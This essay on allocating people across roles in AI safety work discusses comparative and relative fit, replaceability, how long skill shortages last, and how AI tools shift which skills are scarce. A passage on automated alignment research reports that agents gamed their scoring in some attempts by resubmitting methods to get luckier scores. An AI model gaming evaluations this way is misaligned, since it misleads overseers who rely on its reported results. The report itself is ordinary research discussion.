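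Teams lose the most when senior people move. In the supervision example, the researcher who spent half the week on juniors raised the group's total to 24 units. Without that person, the juniors would produce 10, so the group would lose 14 units, more than the 8 the researcher could produce alone. A governance grantmaker similarly said that the loss from taking an effective senior person out of AI safety work is usually huge and may outweigh the benefit. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* adds that people with good strategic judgement tend to have important jobs already and rarely want to leave them.

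Muehlhauser says Coefficient's generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university, and that four of his colleagues who started that way directed a great deal of money within 18 months. A senior researcher who takes such a job may therefore add little beyond what a graduate would have done. But he also says he can hire only so many beginners before he needs experienced people to manage them. So a senior researcher has the strongest case for moving if they would supervise other grantmakers or bring specialist knowledge that beginners lack, such as information security.

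Researchers can also contribute without changing jobs. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* points out that funders usually expect one applicant to identify a gap in the field, design a project to fill it and carry it out. If funders separated these tasks, a researcher could describe a project in detail and let someone else run it.

Hazell himself moved into grantmaking because he wanted an AI safety job after graduate school, Coefficient had the only one open to him, and he was running out of savings. He did not choose it by comparing his impact in different roles, and he concluded that grantmaking was unusually valuable only after he had started.

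### When to stay in research

The best argument for staying in research is that a few researchers may have far more impact than the rest, most of whom are fairly close together. Kidd thinks research impact follows a lognormal distribution, or perhaps a power law, and both have this shape.

Suppose impact is lognormal and the median researcher produces 4 units. If about a sixth of researchers produce more than 2.7 times the median, then about 14% produce more than 12 units and should turn down the operations job in the example, even if it would otherwise stay empty. About 5% produce more than 20 units and should not supervise the juniors who could have managed alone. But if a sixth instead produce more than 1.65 times the median, only 1.4% produce more than 12 units. The advice to a good researcher therefore depends heavily on the spread of impact, and both spreads used here are assumptions.

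The organisers of the generalist programme think the field now gains less from each additional researcher, especially from those outside the top 10%. This is consistent with a lopsided distribution, and it suggests that good but not exceptional researchers have the most reason to consider moving. They also tend to find it hardest to tell whether they are exceptional.

The argument for staying in research also depends on what the research consists of. Kidd told Haimes that the people he regards as the best at creating new agendas, including those who run laboratories, say they already have more ideas than people to test them. If they are right, a researcher with exceptional ideas may do more good by leading a team than by working alone. Other researchers think the existing ideas will all fail, so to them one person with a better idea is worth more than any number of managers. People who agree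 about a researcher's talents can therefore still disagree about whether that person should stay in research.

Leaving research may also be hard to undo. If technical skills are harder to learn on the job than operational ones, as Kidd believes, returning to research after three years in operations is probably harder than returning to management after three years in research. Someone who is unsure should try the other work part-time first, if their employer allows it.

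### Two career decisions

Todd and Matt agreed that Todd would run 80,000 Hours while Matt earned money to fund it. 80,000 Hours explains that the organisation needed only one chief executive, and that one chief executive with plenty of funding was better than two nonprofit workers with little. Two donors would have had fewer good places to give. Their decision was simpler than the one most researchers face, because they were comparing the same two roles and knew each other, so Todd could ask Matt what he would do. A researcher considering the operations post has to estimate the chance that nobody else will take it.

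Greg Lewis moved from medicine into research on biological risks. He had carried out 80,000 Hours' study of how much good clinical medicine does directly, and he concluded that he could do more good outside medical practice. Work on pandemics benefits from medical training and public health connections, though his background was only one of his reasons for the move. He didn't need to be a better researcher than the community's philosophers and programmers, because few of them could have offered what he did. An AI safety researcher with an unusual background, such as a few years in government, could apply the same reasoning to a policy job.

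## How a person can estimate their position relative to others

Greg Lewis knew that few people in effective altruism had medical training, so he could easily see what set him apart. Most people have to work harder to find out how they compare with others who might take the same jobs. They need to judge their personal fit, which is how productive they would be in a role compared with those who usually take it, and their relative fit, which compares them with other members of their community.

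Relative fit is much harder to judge than personal fit. Someone considering three roles can estimate their personal fit from six figures, which are what they would produce in each role and what people in that role usually produce. To find their best role in a community of ten, they need thirty figures, one for each person in each role. Most of these figures are for work that nobody has done. Ana can judge Ben's research by reading his papers, but she can't observe how he would do in policy, and she needs both figures to know which of them should move.

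### Comparing yourself with the wrong people

People tend to compare themselves with whoever is nearby, and their friends often have the same strengths as they do. Some also change the comparison group from one skill to the next without noticing. For example, if Hana could either found an organisation or do research, she might compare her skills as a founder with one group and her research skills with another.

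| | Founding | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Hana | 12 | 6 |
| Each of her three founder friends | 15 | 5 |
| A typical member of her community | 4 | 5 |
| A typical member of the public | 1 | 1 |

Hana spends her time with founders, so she thinks of herself as a slightly weak one, at 80% of their level. She judges her research against the public, where she is six times as good as the typical person, and concludes that she should do research. But if she compares herself with her community on both skills, she is three times as good as the typical member at founding and only 1.2 times as good at research. Comparing herself with the public on both also favours founding.

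Hana also has to choose the right group, because comparing herself with her friends on both skills makes research look better again. The right group depends on who would otherwise take the job. If funders will back three new organisations, her friends can found all three. Hana could only found one by displacing a friend, and the two of them would then produce 12 + 5 = 17 instead of 15 + 6 = 21, so she should do research. If funders will back four, the last opening would otherwise go to a typical member. Hana and that member produce 12 + 5 = 17 if she takes it and 4 + 6 = 10 if she doesn't, so she should found something. Her friends are better founders, but that doesn't matter here because they already have openings.

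The opposite mistake is to compare yourself with the public when the other candidates are unusually good. 80,000 Hours often hears from people who conclude that they should earn to give because they have high earning potential. But some people working directly on the community's problems could donate more than $500,000 a year if they took well-paid jobs instead, so even a very high earner may be relatively better suited to direct work. Others conclude that they should do research because they are analytical, although the community is full of analytical people.

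If employers can easily hire capable outsiders, as they usually can for payroll or accounting, a member of the AI safety community should compare themselves with the whole profession. Being the best accountant among AI safety researchers matters little if the employer would otherwise hire a better one from outside the community.

### Comparing two people directly

The best evidence comes from people who know one another and are considering the same few roles, as Todd and Matt were when they decided who should run their charity. People in this situation can list the possible ways to fill the roles, estimate what each would produce, and ask one another whether they would actually move.

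The method also works within a team. 80,000 Hours imagines a start-up whose founders are all excellent engineers but only average at everything else. The start-up needs one engineer, one salesperson and one manager, so the two founders who give up least by leaving engineering should take the other two roles. 80,000 Hours divided its own staff between research and career coaching in a similar way.

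Even so, the people making the estimates care about the result. A founder who dislikes selling may understate how well they would do it, and a modest founder may give up a role they should keep. A small group can also overlook outsiders. If the start-up could hire a good salesperson, two founders could stay in the roles that suit them better.

### What to ask a hiring manager

Most applicants don't know the other candidates, but the hiring manager has met them. 80,000 Hours suggests asking how much impact the applicant would have in the role, how much the other candidates would have, and what those candidates would do if they didn't get it. To put a number on this, the applicant can ask the manager to choose between having them on staff and receiving a yearly donation of a given size. The amount at which the manager has no preference is a very rough measure of what the applicant's work is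 worth to the organisation.

Suppose that someone has two offers, that each employer would certainly hire the runner-up instead, and that the managers give these answers.

| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly donation worth as much as the applicant | $150,000 | $110,000 |
| Yearly donation worth as much as the runner-up | $120,000 | $50,000 |
| Difference | $30,000 | $60,000 |
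| Value of what the runner-up would do elsewhere | $90,000 | $0 |
| Total | $120,000 | $60,000 |

As a first pass, 80,000 Hours recommends the job where the difference is largest, which is B's. But A's runner-up has other good work to go to and B's does not, so A is the better choice once the applicant counts that work. The figures also need adjusting if a dollar does more good at one organisation than at the other. If it does twice as much good at B as at A, B's total counts double and the offers are equally good.

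Managers know much more about how candidates would do in the job on offer than about what they would do elsewhere. They may still know something useful about the alternatives, because people who narrowly miss one job often get another offer at about the same time, and some employers recommend them to other organisations. The manager may also say that there is no runner-up, which settles the question of replaceability.

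Hiring managers disagree about how much better the top candidate usually is than the next. One recruiter with more than six years' experience at an effective altruism organisation couldn't remember a case where the top two were indistinguishable, and thought the best might often be twice as valuable as the second. Someone who hires mostly for operations jobs elsewhere usually ends up choosing almost arbitrarily between several good people. Their organisations may look for different things, since the second filters less heavily for shared values. Neither can check their impression properly, because employers almost never hire their second choice as well and compare the two.

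If the manager won't give a figure, an applicant can start from two thirds, the figure implied by the averages in the Rethink Priorities survey. The true gap may be smaller, because managers have some reason to tell the people they hope to hire that nobody else would do as well.

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) explains that how replaceable the best applicant is depends on how ability varies among applicants, not just on how many apply. If ability is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best two of 9 applicants are 10 points apart on average, and the best two of 99 are only 1 point apart. If ability instead follows a power law in which, for every eight people who reach a given standard, one reaches twice that standard, the best applicant is on average 1.5 times as good as the next, whether 10 people apply or 1,000. So someone who wins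 a popular job that almost anyone could learn is probably easy to replace, but someone who wins a research post may not be, if research ability is as unevenly distributed as many people in the field believe.

### Work trials and rejections

In a work trial, a candidate does a sample of the job while the employer watches. This gives both of them evidence of how well the candidate would do that job, and the employer can compare candidates directly if several do the same task. Candidates rarely see each other's work, so they should ask the employer how they compared. According to MATS Research, employers want standard evaluations from fellowship mentors that cover research taste, speed, communication and independence. A fellow who gets one could learn, for example, that they communicate better than most fellows but choose worse research questions, which would be a reason to consider policy or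 research management.

A trial gives a person evidence only about the job they try. Someone who does well in a research trial learns more about their research ability, but not about whether they should be in operations. They would learn more from a short trial in each than from a longer trial in research alone.

One rejection shows little about a person's ability. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, from its writer's unpublished research, that many technical research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Such a programme would reject someone at the 90th percentile of applicants even if its selectors made no mistakes. Selectors do make mistakes, since reviewers facing thousands of applications can spend very little time on each. Programmes that look alike may also want different people. Ten rejections from research programmes and two offers from policy groups are much better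 evidence of where someone is relatively strong.

### Which skills are common

An applicant who can't find out about particular rivals can still consider which skills are common. 80,000 Hours wanted a survey of community members' skills to compare with its surveys of the skills leaders need. Rethink Charity asked about skills in its 2019 survey of people in effective altruism, and 1,206 people listed the areas in which they had at least three years of work experience or graduate study.

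| Skill | Share with at least three years' experience |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | 27% |
| Management | 18% |
| Maths and statistics | 17% |
| Operations | 11% |
| Government and policy | 10% |
| Machine learning | 9% |
| Generalist research | 6% |
| Technical AI safety | 1% |

Of the three most common skills, only management was also among the leaders' greatest needs. A manager might still be in demand, while a software engineer would face many competitors. But the share of members with each skill isn't directly comparable with the leaders' answers. If 10% of members have policy experience, that could be too many or too few, depending on the number of policy jobs.

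Rethink Charity compared people who had worked at effective altruism organisations with people who wanted to but hadn't. Management experience was more common among those who had (31%) than among those who hadn't (21%). This suggests that people with management experience were more likely to be hired. But some of them probably gained that experience in those jobs, so the gap probably exaggerates how much it helped.

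Counting the people who have a skill has misled career advisers before. Todd (2016), in *Is the community short of software engineers after all?*, recalled that 80,000 Hours had discouraged people from software engineering because the community seemed to have too many engineers. Five organisations, including 80,000 Hours, then tried to hire engineers who shared their aims, and he didn't think any of them had found it easy. Engineers who have well-paid jobs or want to live elsewhere are counted but don't apply. Counts also don't measure how good people are at the skill. Effective altruism attracts many promising philosophers, so a philosopher needs to be exceptional to get a post there, even when leaders want more philosophy research.

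*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives the best recent figure for the field. It forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, in a field with perhaps a few thousand workers. Most of these fellows are junior, so a new researcher can expect far more competition from people with a similar record than a new programme manager can. An experienced researcher who can supervise others is much less likely to be competing with the fellows.

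### A formula for combining the evidence

80,000 Hours suggests a formula for weighing relative fit against other considerations, and calls it very rough:

long-term impact = (career capital + role impact) × (personal fit + relative fit)

Career capital means the skills, contacts and credentials that a job provides for later work. Role impact is how much good someone can usually do in the role.

The example of Carlie and Dave is a simple test of the formula. If we leave out career capital and let Carlie stand for both the usual worker and the rest of the community, the role impacts are what she would produce, 2 in research and 7 in outreach. Dave would produce 1 and 4, so both his fits are 1/2 (0.5) in research and 4/7 (0.57) in outreach. He scores 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2 for research and 7 × (0.57 + 0.57) = 8 for outreach. But with one opening in each role, Dave should do research, so the formula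 gives the wrong answer. Giving more weight to relative fit wouldn't help, because his relative fit is also higher in outreach.

Dave can get the right answer by counting only the value outreach would have after Carlie fills the opening. That value is zero, and the value of research is 2, so research is the better choice. 80,000 Hours does say that people in a community should judge a role's impact by looking for good roles that have too few people. But this requires Dave to know what Carlie will do before he uses the formula, and if he knows that, he doesn't need the formula.

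An engineer choosing between engineering and operations roles that offer the same impact and career capital can compare their fit for each, where a fit of 1 means being as productive as the comparison group. These ratios are a better guide in a larger field, where each role can take more people.

| | Personal fit | Relative fit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Operations | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

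The engineer is better than most engineers but worse than the engineers in this community, which is short of people who can run an office. Based on personal fit alone, they should stay in engineering, but operations is the better choice once they also consider relative fit.

Adding a person's fit relative to their community to their fit relative to typical professionals assumes that the two matter equally and that more of one can make up for less of the other. The sum can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose nobody in a community lobbies well, and one member is twice as good at it as the rest but only 30% as good as a typical professional. Their fits for lobbying add up to 2.3, compared with 2.1 for a research job where their fits are 1.1 and 1.0. But if the employer could hire a professional lobbyist, the member should take the research job.

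80,000 Hours keeps personal fit in the formula partly because people who are good at their jobs gain better credentials and are more likely to stay, and partly because communities respond only in part to what their members do. It adds that the weight on relative fit should depend on how responsive the community is and on how much a person can find out about others. An easy way to do this is to replace the sum with a weighted average, in which relative fit gets a weight between 0 and 1 and personal fit gets the rest. In an unresponsive community, the weight on relative fit is near 0. The engineer should choose operations if that weight is above one third, and the original formula in effect sets it at one half.

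If the engineer has only a vague idea of how good their colleagues are, they could also move each relative fit halfway back towards personal fit, to 1.05 for engineering and 1.2 for operations. With equal weights, engineering then scores 1.175 and operations 1.1. A vague impression that a community lacks operations staff is therefore not enough to justify the engineer's move to operations, though a hiring manager's confirmation might be.

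### Belonging to several communities

Many people who work on AI safety also belong to the effective altruism community, which only partly overlaps with the AI safety community. 80,000 Hours says that they should ideally compare themselves with members of both, giving more weight to the community whose aims they share more closely and whose members respond more to their choices. It describes communities as rings around a person, from close friends out to the world economy, that matter less the further out they are.

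Suppose a philosopher's relative fit for philosophy is 0.7 among effective altruists, who include many good philosophers, and 1.3 among AI safety workers. Their relative fit for management is 1.0 in both groups. If AI safety workers get two thirds of the weight, the philosopher's average fit for philosophy is 1.1, so they should choose philosophy. If effective altruists get two thirds, the average is 0.9, so they should choose management.

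The weights are hard to justify precisely, and they matter less when the person has a particular job in mind. If candidates from both communities would apply for it, the philosopher should compare themselves with those candidates. 80,000 Hours expects that considering personal fit and relative fit within the one community that matters most captures much of what is important.

### Where to start, and when to move

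Because relative fit is so uncertain, 80,000 Hours advises people to first rank roles by the impact they would have in each if they ignored coordination. It then advises them to adjust the ranking as they learn how they compare with others, by an amount that depends on how strong the evidence is.

The closer a person's best options are, the more evidence they need about other people. Ben is so much better at research than at policy that almost nothing he could learn about others would justify a move, so he can safely skip looking into it. Ana is nearly as good at policy as at research, so she should find out what Ben would do before she accepts the research post.

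The default fails when many people share the same ranking and none of them has evidence about the others. If 20 similar people all rank research just above operations, and there is room for 10 researchers, all 20 apply for research and nobody applies for operations. The 10 who are rejected then learn that they should have looked elsewhere. They lose a few months if they were applying for jobs, but years if they had to complete a doctorate first, so people choosing a long course of training should look for evidence about others before they start.

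## How field growth and AI research tools change which skills are scarce

People who choose a long course of training also have to guess which skills employers will still be short of when they finish. Someone who starts a four-year doctorate in late 2026 will look for a job at the end of 2030. Surveys describe only the shortages employers have when they answer, and some shortages end within a year, as the shortage of web developers did.

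### How long a shortage has to last

Suppose someone can do junior research worth 4 units a year, or train as an information security specialist. One more specialist is worth 10 units a year today, but that value falls steadily to 4 as other people train for the same job. The person produces nothing while training, so they give up 4 units of research for each year of it.

If training takes 2 years and the shortage lasts 8, the extra value falls from 6 units a year to 4.5 by the time the person qualifies, then to zero over the next 6 years. The person gains 4.5 × 6 ÷ 2 = 13.5 units after qualifying and loses 8 during training, for a net gain of 5.5. The table shows the net gain for other cases.

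| Length of training | Shortage lasts 5 years | Shortage lasts 8 years | Shortage lasts 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.6 | 14.4 | 26.3 |
| 2 years | −2.6 | 5.5 | 17.0 |
| 3 years | −9.6 | −2.6 | 8.3 |

With these figures, retraining is worthwhile only if the shortage lasts at least three times as long as the training. That multiple would fall to 2.2 if the extra value started at 12 units instead of 6, and rise to almost 6 if it started at 2. People who can train in the evenings or on a paid fellowship give up less, so retraining can be worthwhile for them even if the shortage is shorter.

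A shortage also lasts longer when the scarce skill takes longer to learn, because other people need that time to train. Newcomers can finish a research fellowship in a few months, and more than 2,000 people are expected to do so in 2026, so a shortage of junior researchers would not last long. But the field needs at least five years to develop a supervisor with five years' experience, unless it recruits one from elsewhere.

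Fast growth makes experienced people even scarcer. 80,000 Hours counts a few dozen full-time AI safety workers in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025. If "a few dozen" means 50, the field grew by about 45% a year. At that rate it becomes 6.4 times as large in five years, so at most about one worker in six can have five years' experience in it. If growth slowed to 10% a year for five years, the share could rise to about three in five. The shortage of supervisors should therefore last while the field grows quickly and ease a few years after growth slows.

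Some shortages have lasted a long time. Leaders wanted managers and policy experts in 2017 and were still asking for chiefs of staff and people with policy experience in 2025. Information security stood out both in the 2023 survey of experts and in AI companies' later job postings. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, so they can't show whether any of these shortages grew or shrank. But in the example, eight years is long enough to make two years of training worthwhile. Past shortages are a less reliable guide to future ones now that AI systems have begun to do some of the work.

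### How AI tools change the table

AI tools change the figures in an allocation table, some of them much more than others.

Suppose each research project takes a safety team one person-month to think of the idea and judge the results, and three person-months to run the experiments. A team of eight should put two people on ideas and six on experiments, and it will finish two projects a month. If AI tools then make the experiments three times as fast and nobody changes role, the team still finishes two projects a month, and four of the six experimenters have nothing to do. If two of them can learn to work on ideas, the team finishes four projects a month.

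The shadow prices have changed too. If nobody can change role, one more experimenter now adds nothing, while one more person with good ideas adds a finished idea every month. Before the tools arrived, an extra person with good ideas would have added nothing, because nobody was free to test the extra idea. Even if experiments took no time, the eight people could finish at most eight ideas a month, four times as many as at the start.

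Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, makes a similar argument about software. If programmers can't finish anything without doing work besides coding, faster coding can raise their output only so far. If that other work takes half their time, their output can at most double. Some of his colleagues disagree with his model. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes such a limit at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude, the company's AI model, writes it.

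The scarce skill can also shift within a single profession. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), one of the company's models found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in a few weeks. Defenders now have more trouble repairing flaws than finding them. Someone who trained for years to find vulnerabilities might still get a security job, but that skill would be less scarce.

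### What employers expected in late 2025

The employers MATS Research interviewed in the last quarter of 2025 expected much the same shift from running experiments to choosing them. Some teams at leading AI companies said the way they worked had "completely changed" in three years. They were moving towards agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) that could build entire software features.

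Senior engineers got much more out of AI coding tools than junior ones. An experienced engineer notices when the AI's code is badly designed and tells it what to fix. Junior engineers often accept the code, and someone has to rewrite it later. Suppose a senior engineer produces 6 units of work and a junior produces 2. If a tool triples the senior's output and raises the junior's by only half, the senior now produces 18 units and the junior 3. The employer then has more reason to look for seniors.

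Employers expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years (late 2027 to late 2030). They expected research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones, to become more important. They also expected to value strategic judgement, skill with people and the ability to direct AI systems. Because of this shift, most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who create new agendas, to become more valuable within two years.

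Teichman, the interviewer, told a reader that AI companies still wanted Iterators but admitted that AI would largely replace those skills in a few years. At a minimum, they now wanted Iterators with exceptional taste. Some interviewees suggested that new agendas might produce results sooner once AI could test them. A Connector would then need fewer colleagues, which would weaken the old argument that a field needs only a few founders and many employees.

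These were impressions, and employers' forecasts may prove wrong. Even if employers are right about demand, they can make their own shortage worse. If they stop hiring juniors because AI can do junior work, fewer people will learn to spot bad code.

### What AI systems were doing by late 2026

The best evidence on whether these forecasts are coming true comes from Anthropic, which has published more about its own use of AI than most companies. Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase. In a standard test, Claude tries to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The best Claude model made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

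In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development its AI performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that AI "collaborates" when it does large pieces of a task under close direction, and "leads" when it does most of the task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. It collaborated on or led more than 90%, but did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they warrant some caution.

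AI agents have also done well at one kind of safety research, fixing known faults in language models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten such faults, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a way to retrain the model, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, looked at the scores and tried again. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to larger models.

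Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was not quite fair. The human researchers could submit an idea only once, without seeing how it scored, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues read the results as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine the best ones. The search for methods, which the agents did here, is the Iterators' job in the MATS types.

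The agents could do this because someone had already built good tests. A new or rare fault has no test, and some faults appear only when a model works for days, which makes each attempt slow. Agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score, and the agents monitored for that figure weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Someone has to keep checking their work, and people who can build tests for dangers nobody has measured yet should become more valuable as agents improve.

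In another project, published in April 2026, agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. According to Anthropic, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected scores in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the question and set the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that companies release. Anthropic reports that Claude is still much worse than people at judging which goals to pursue, the ability that employers interviewed by MATS expected to become more important.

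AI's weakness in research taste may be shrinking. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another model, which could see how each session ended, preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Because the sample includes only moments when people had made mistakes, the figures don't show that AI has better judgement overall. But the 13-point rise in five months is a reason not to assume that research taste will stay scarce for a whole career.

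### Has research itself become faster?

Measured gains in research speed are much smaller than the several-fold increase one might expect if AI does most of the coding. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its work a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. In a confidential version, which METR read, the company put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2x and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

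METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In November it estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's view that the true multiple could be closer to 1.3 or 3. METR thinks AI caused most of the speed-up, mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone.

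METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest evidence so far that research has sped up, since an outside group produced it. But readers can't check it fully because, as METR discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The tests mostly have clear answers, so they don't show how much faster the less clear-cut parts of research have become.

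Staff at Anthropic report far larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the company's best unreleased model said they were about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. Surveys like this are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier one in May, criticised its small sample and wording, and pointed to research showing that people judge their own speed-up badly.

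Even accurate reports of that kind would not imply that research is 12 times as fast, because experiments still take computing time and people still have to decide what to do with the results. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research nonprofit Redwood Research, the writer guesses that workers would have to be about 5 times as fast for AI progress to double.

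The gap between 12 and 2 suggests that something other than routine technical work now limits the pace of research, and people who can supply it will be scarce. Part of that limit is computing power, which people can't supply through their choice of career. The rest probably includes review, judgement and management. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident in that conclusion. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself.

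These figures also come from one very well-funded company, whose fastest gains depend on models that outsiders can't use. A nonprofit with ten staff and a small computing budget may need people to write code for some time after Anthropic no longer does. The figures don't measure hiring. A company whose junior engineers produce more might hire fewer or more of them, depending on how much useful work remains to be done.

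Forecasts of how fast AI will automate research vary widely. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's index and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extrapolating from a few months of data is risky, but people choosing training now should give that outcome some weight.

Suppose a shortage is equally likely to last 3 years, because AI takes over the work, or 12 years. With the figures from the training example, one year of training is worth 0 in the first case and 26.3 in the second, an average of about 13. Two years of training are worth 5 on average. Three years of training lose about 2 on average, because in the first case the person qualifies just as the shortage ends. Uncertainty about AI is therefore a reason to prefer short training and jobs that teach useful skills while producing something now.

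### Does comparative advantage guarantee people a role?

Under certain conditions, people will always have a comparative advantage in something, even if AI is better than they are at everything. People often cite this in response to worries about automation, but it is less reassuring than it seems.

Suppose an AI agent can analyse 50 experiments or write 10 reports in an hour, while a person can analyse one experiment or write one report. The agent gives up 5 analyses for each report it writes, and the person gives up only one, so the person has the comparative advantage in reports. If the person spends an hour writing a report that the agent would otherwise have written, the agent can use the six minutes it saves to analyse 5 more experiments. The person therefore adds 5 analyses by writing the report, compared with one by analysing experiments directly.

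But if computing costs $4 an hour, as it did for Chen and colleagues' agents, a tenth of an hour costs 40 cents. An employer who can buy as much computing as it wants should never pay more than that for the report. If a manager has to spend even one minute checking the person's work, the employer would do better to leave the report to the agent. If the person has something better to do elsewhere, they should usually do that instead. Ricardo's argument shows that both sides can gain from dividing the work, but the person's gain may be too small to live on.

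It also depends on computing power being limited. If an organisation had more than it could use, the agent would give up nothing by writing the report, and the person would add nothing by writing it first. The opposite case, where an organisation can't get more computing power, may be more relevant to safety work. An hour of an agent's time is then worth whatever else it would have produced, which may be far more than $4.

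Safety teams seem more likely than most to be short of computing power. Raj reports that Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing for safety work in one week of July 2026. Anthropic says this is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of people's time without using much computing. But where computing is the limit, people can add a great deal by deciding which experiments to skip. If a team has $1 million to spend on experiments and learns something from half of them, a person who raises that share to 60% adds as much as another $200,000 of computing would.

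A person with good research taste is valuable because they choose better than the agents do, which is an absolute advantage. Anthropic instead calls research taste and judgement an area of human comparative advantage "for now". The distinction matters for pay and planning. As long as people judge results better than agents do, and results can't be used until someone has judged them, faster agents make a good judge more valuable. Once agents judge equally well and cost $4 an hour, the judge is in the same position as the person writing reports. The value of a career built on research taste therefore depends on how long agents take to reach that point.

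### Jobs that need a person's authority or trust

Rules require a person in some jobs. Only a person can vote in a legislature, hold a security clearance or take legal responsibility for a charity's grants. In an allocation table, the AI's figure for such a role is zero, however good its work would be. Officials can change these rules but usually take years to do so, so the rules are more likely to last than a gap in ability that AI developers are trying to close.

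Trust protects other jobs less firmly. A negotiator can make credible promises because the other side knows whom to blame if they are broken. AI safety employers can rely on references because the people who give them have reputations to lose. People who run fellowships are usually sceptical of letting language models review applications, except to reject obvious mismatches. This protection depends on attitudes, so it could weaken within a few years if AI systems prove reliable at these tasks.

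Only part of the work in these jobs needs a person. A policy adviser may spend one day a week meeting officials and four days reading and drafting. If AI does the reading and drafting, one adviser could spend all five days in meetings, and the office might need one adviser instead of five. It could also keep all five and work on more bills, if enough officials are willing to meet them. An adviser whom officials call for advice is in a much stronger position than one who writes the clearest briefings, although an employer might have valued them equally in 2024.

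Most of the field's other work divides the same way. In operations, AI can prepare payroll and contracts, but someone has to sign them and deal with an employee who is about to quit. A grantmaker can more easily delegate the first reading of a budget to AI than the decision to back an unknown founder. The need for a person protects technical research the least, because nobody needs a licence to run an experiment, and a method that passes a good test works no matter who thought of it. The exceptions are decisions for which someone must be accountable, such as whether a model is safe to release.

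Someone equally good at research and policy therefore has a reason to lean towards policy, regardless of today's vacancies. The reason isn't decisive, because if AI produces many safety methods, the field will need people in government who can tell which ones work, and a few years of research may be the best preparation for that job.

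## Why communities fail to allocate people well

Some people who would do more good in policy or management go into research anyway, because research pays better, carries more prestige or has a clearer way in. Others never hear about the job that would suit them, or they apply and the employer spends half a minute on their application. Even if everyone involved chooses sensibly, the field can have many candidates for some jobs and almost none for others.

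### Pay and status

In Rosen's model, workers who choose the best-paid activity open to them produce an efficient allocation, as long as the rates of pay are right. The rates in AI safety are wrong because AI companies earn money from better models and bid for the people who can build them, while most of the people safety work would protect never pay for it. 80,000 Hours lists effects on outsiders, which economists call externalities, among the reasons markets fail.

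Standout AI researchers receive $5 million or more a year, according to Brookings' *Researchers united*. Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that runs AI safety training programmes, offers its programme heads up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, about a twentieth as much.

Few people have both of those offers, but smaller differences matter too. Suppose someone would produce 8 units of impact in a research job paying $200,000, or 12 running a fellowship for $150,000. A funder that values a unit at more than $12,500 should pay the extra $50,000 to match the research salary. But the funder would have to know the person's impact in both jobs, and it usually sees only a vacancy and a salary request.

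Paying more also has a drawback. 80,000 Hours suspects that some shortages come from principal–agent problems. A manager can't watch everything an employee does, and an employee whose aims differ even slightly from the employer's will drift towards their own. Research and programme management are hard to check, so an employer who doubles the salary gets more applicants but has more trouble telling which of them care about the work. Some employers told interviewers in 2026 that low pay was a useful test, since anyone who applied at those salaries was probably committed.

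The same test removes committed people who can't afford it. The interviewers also spoke to 18 experienced professionals who had tried to move into AI safety. Three had won transition grants or paid fellowships, and seven could no longer justify the effort.

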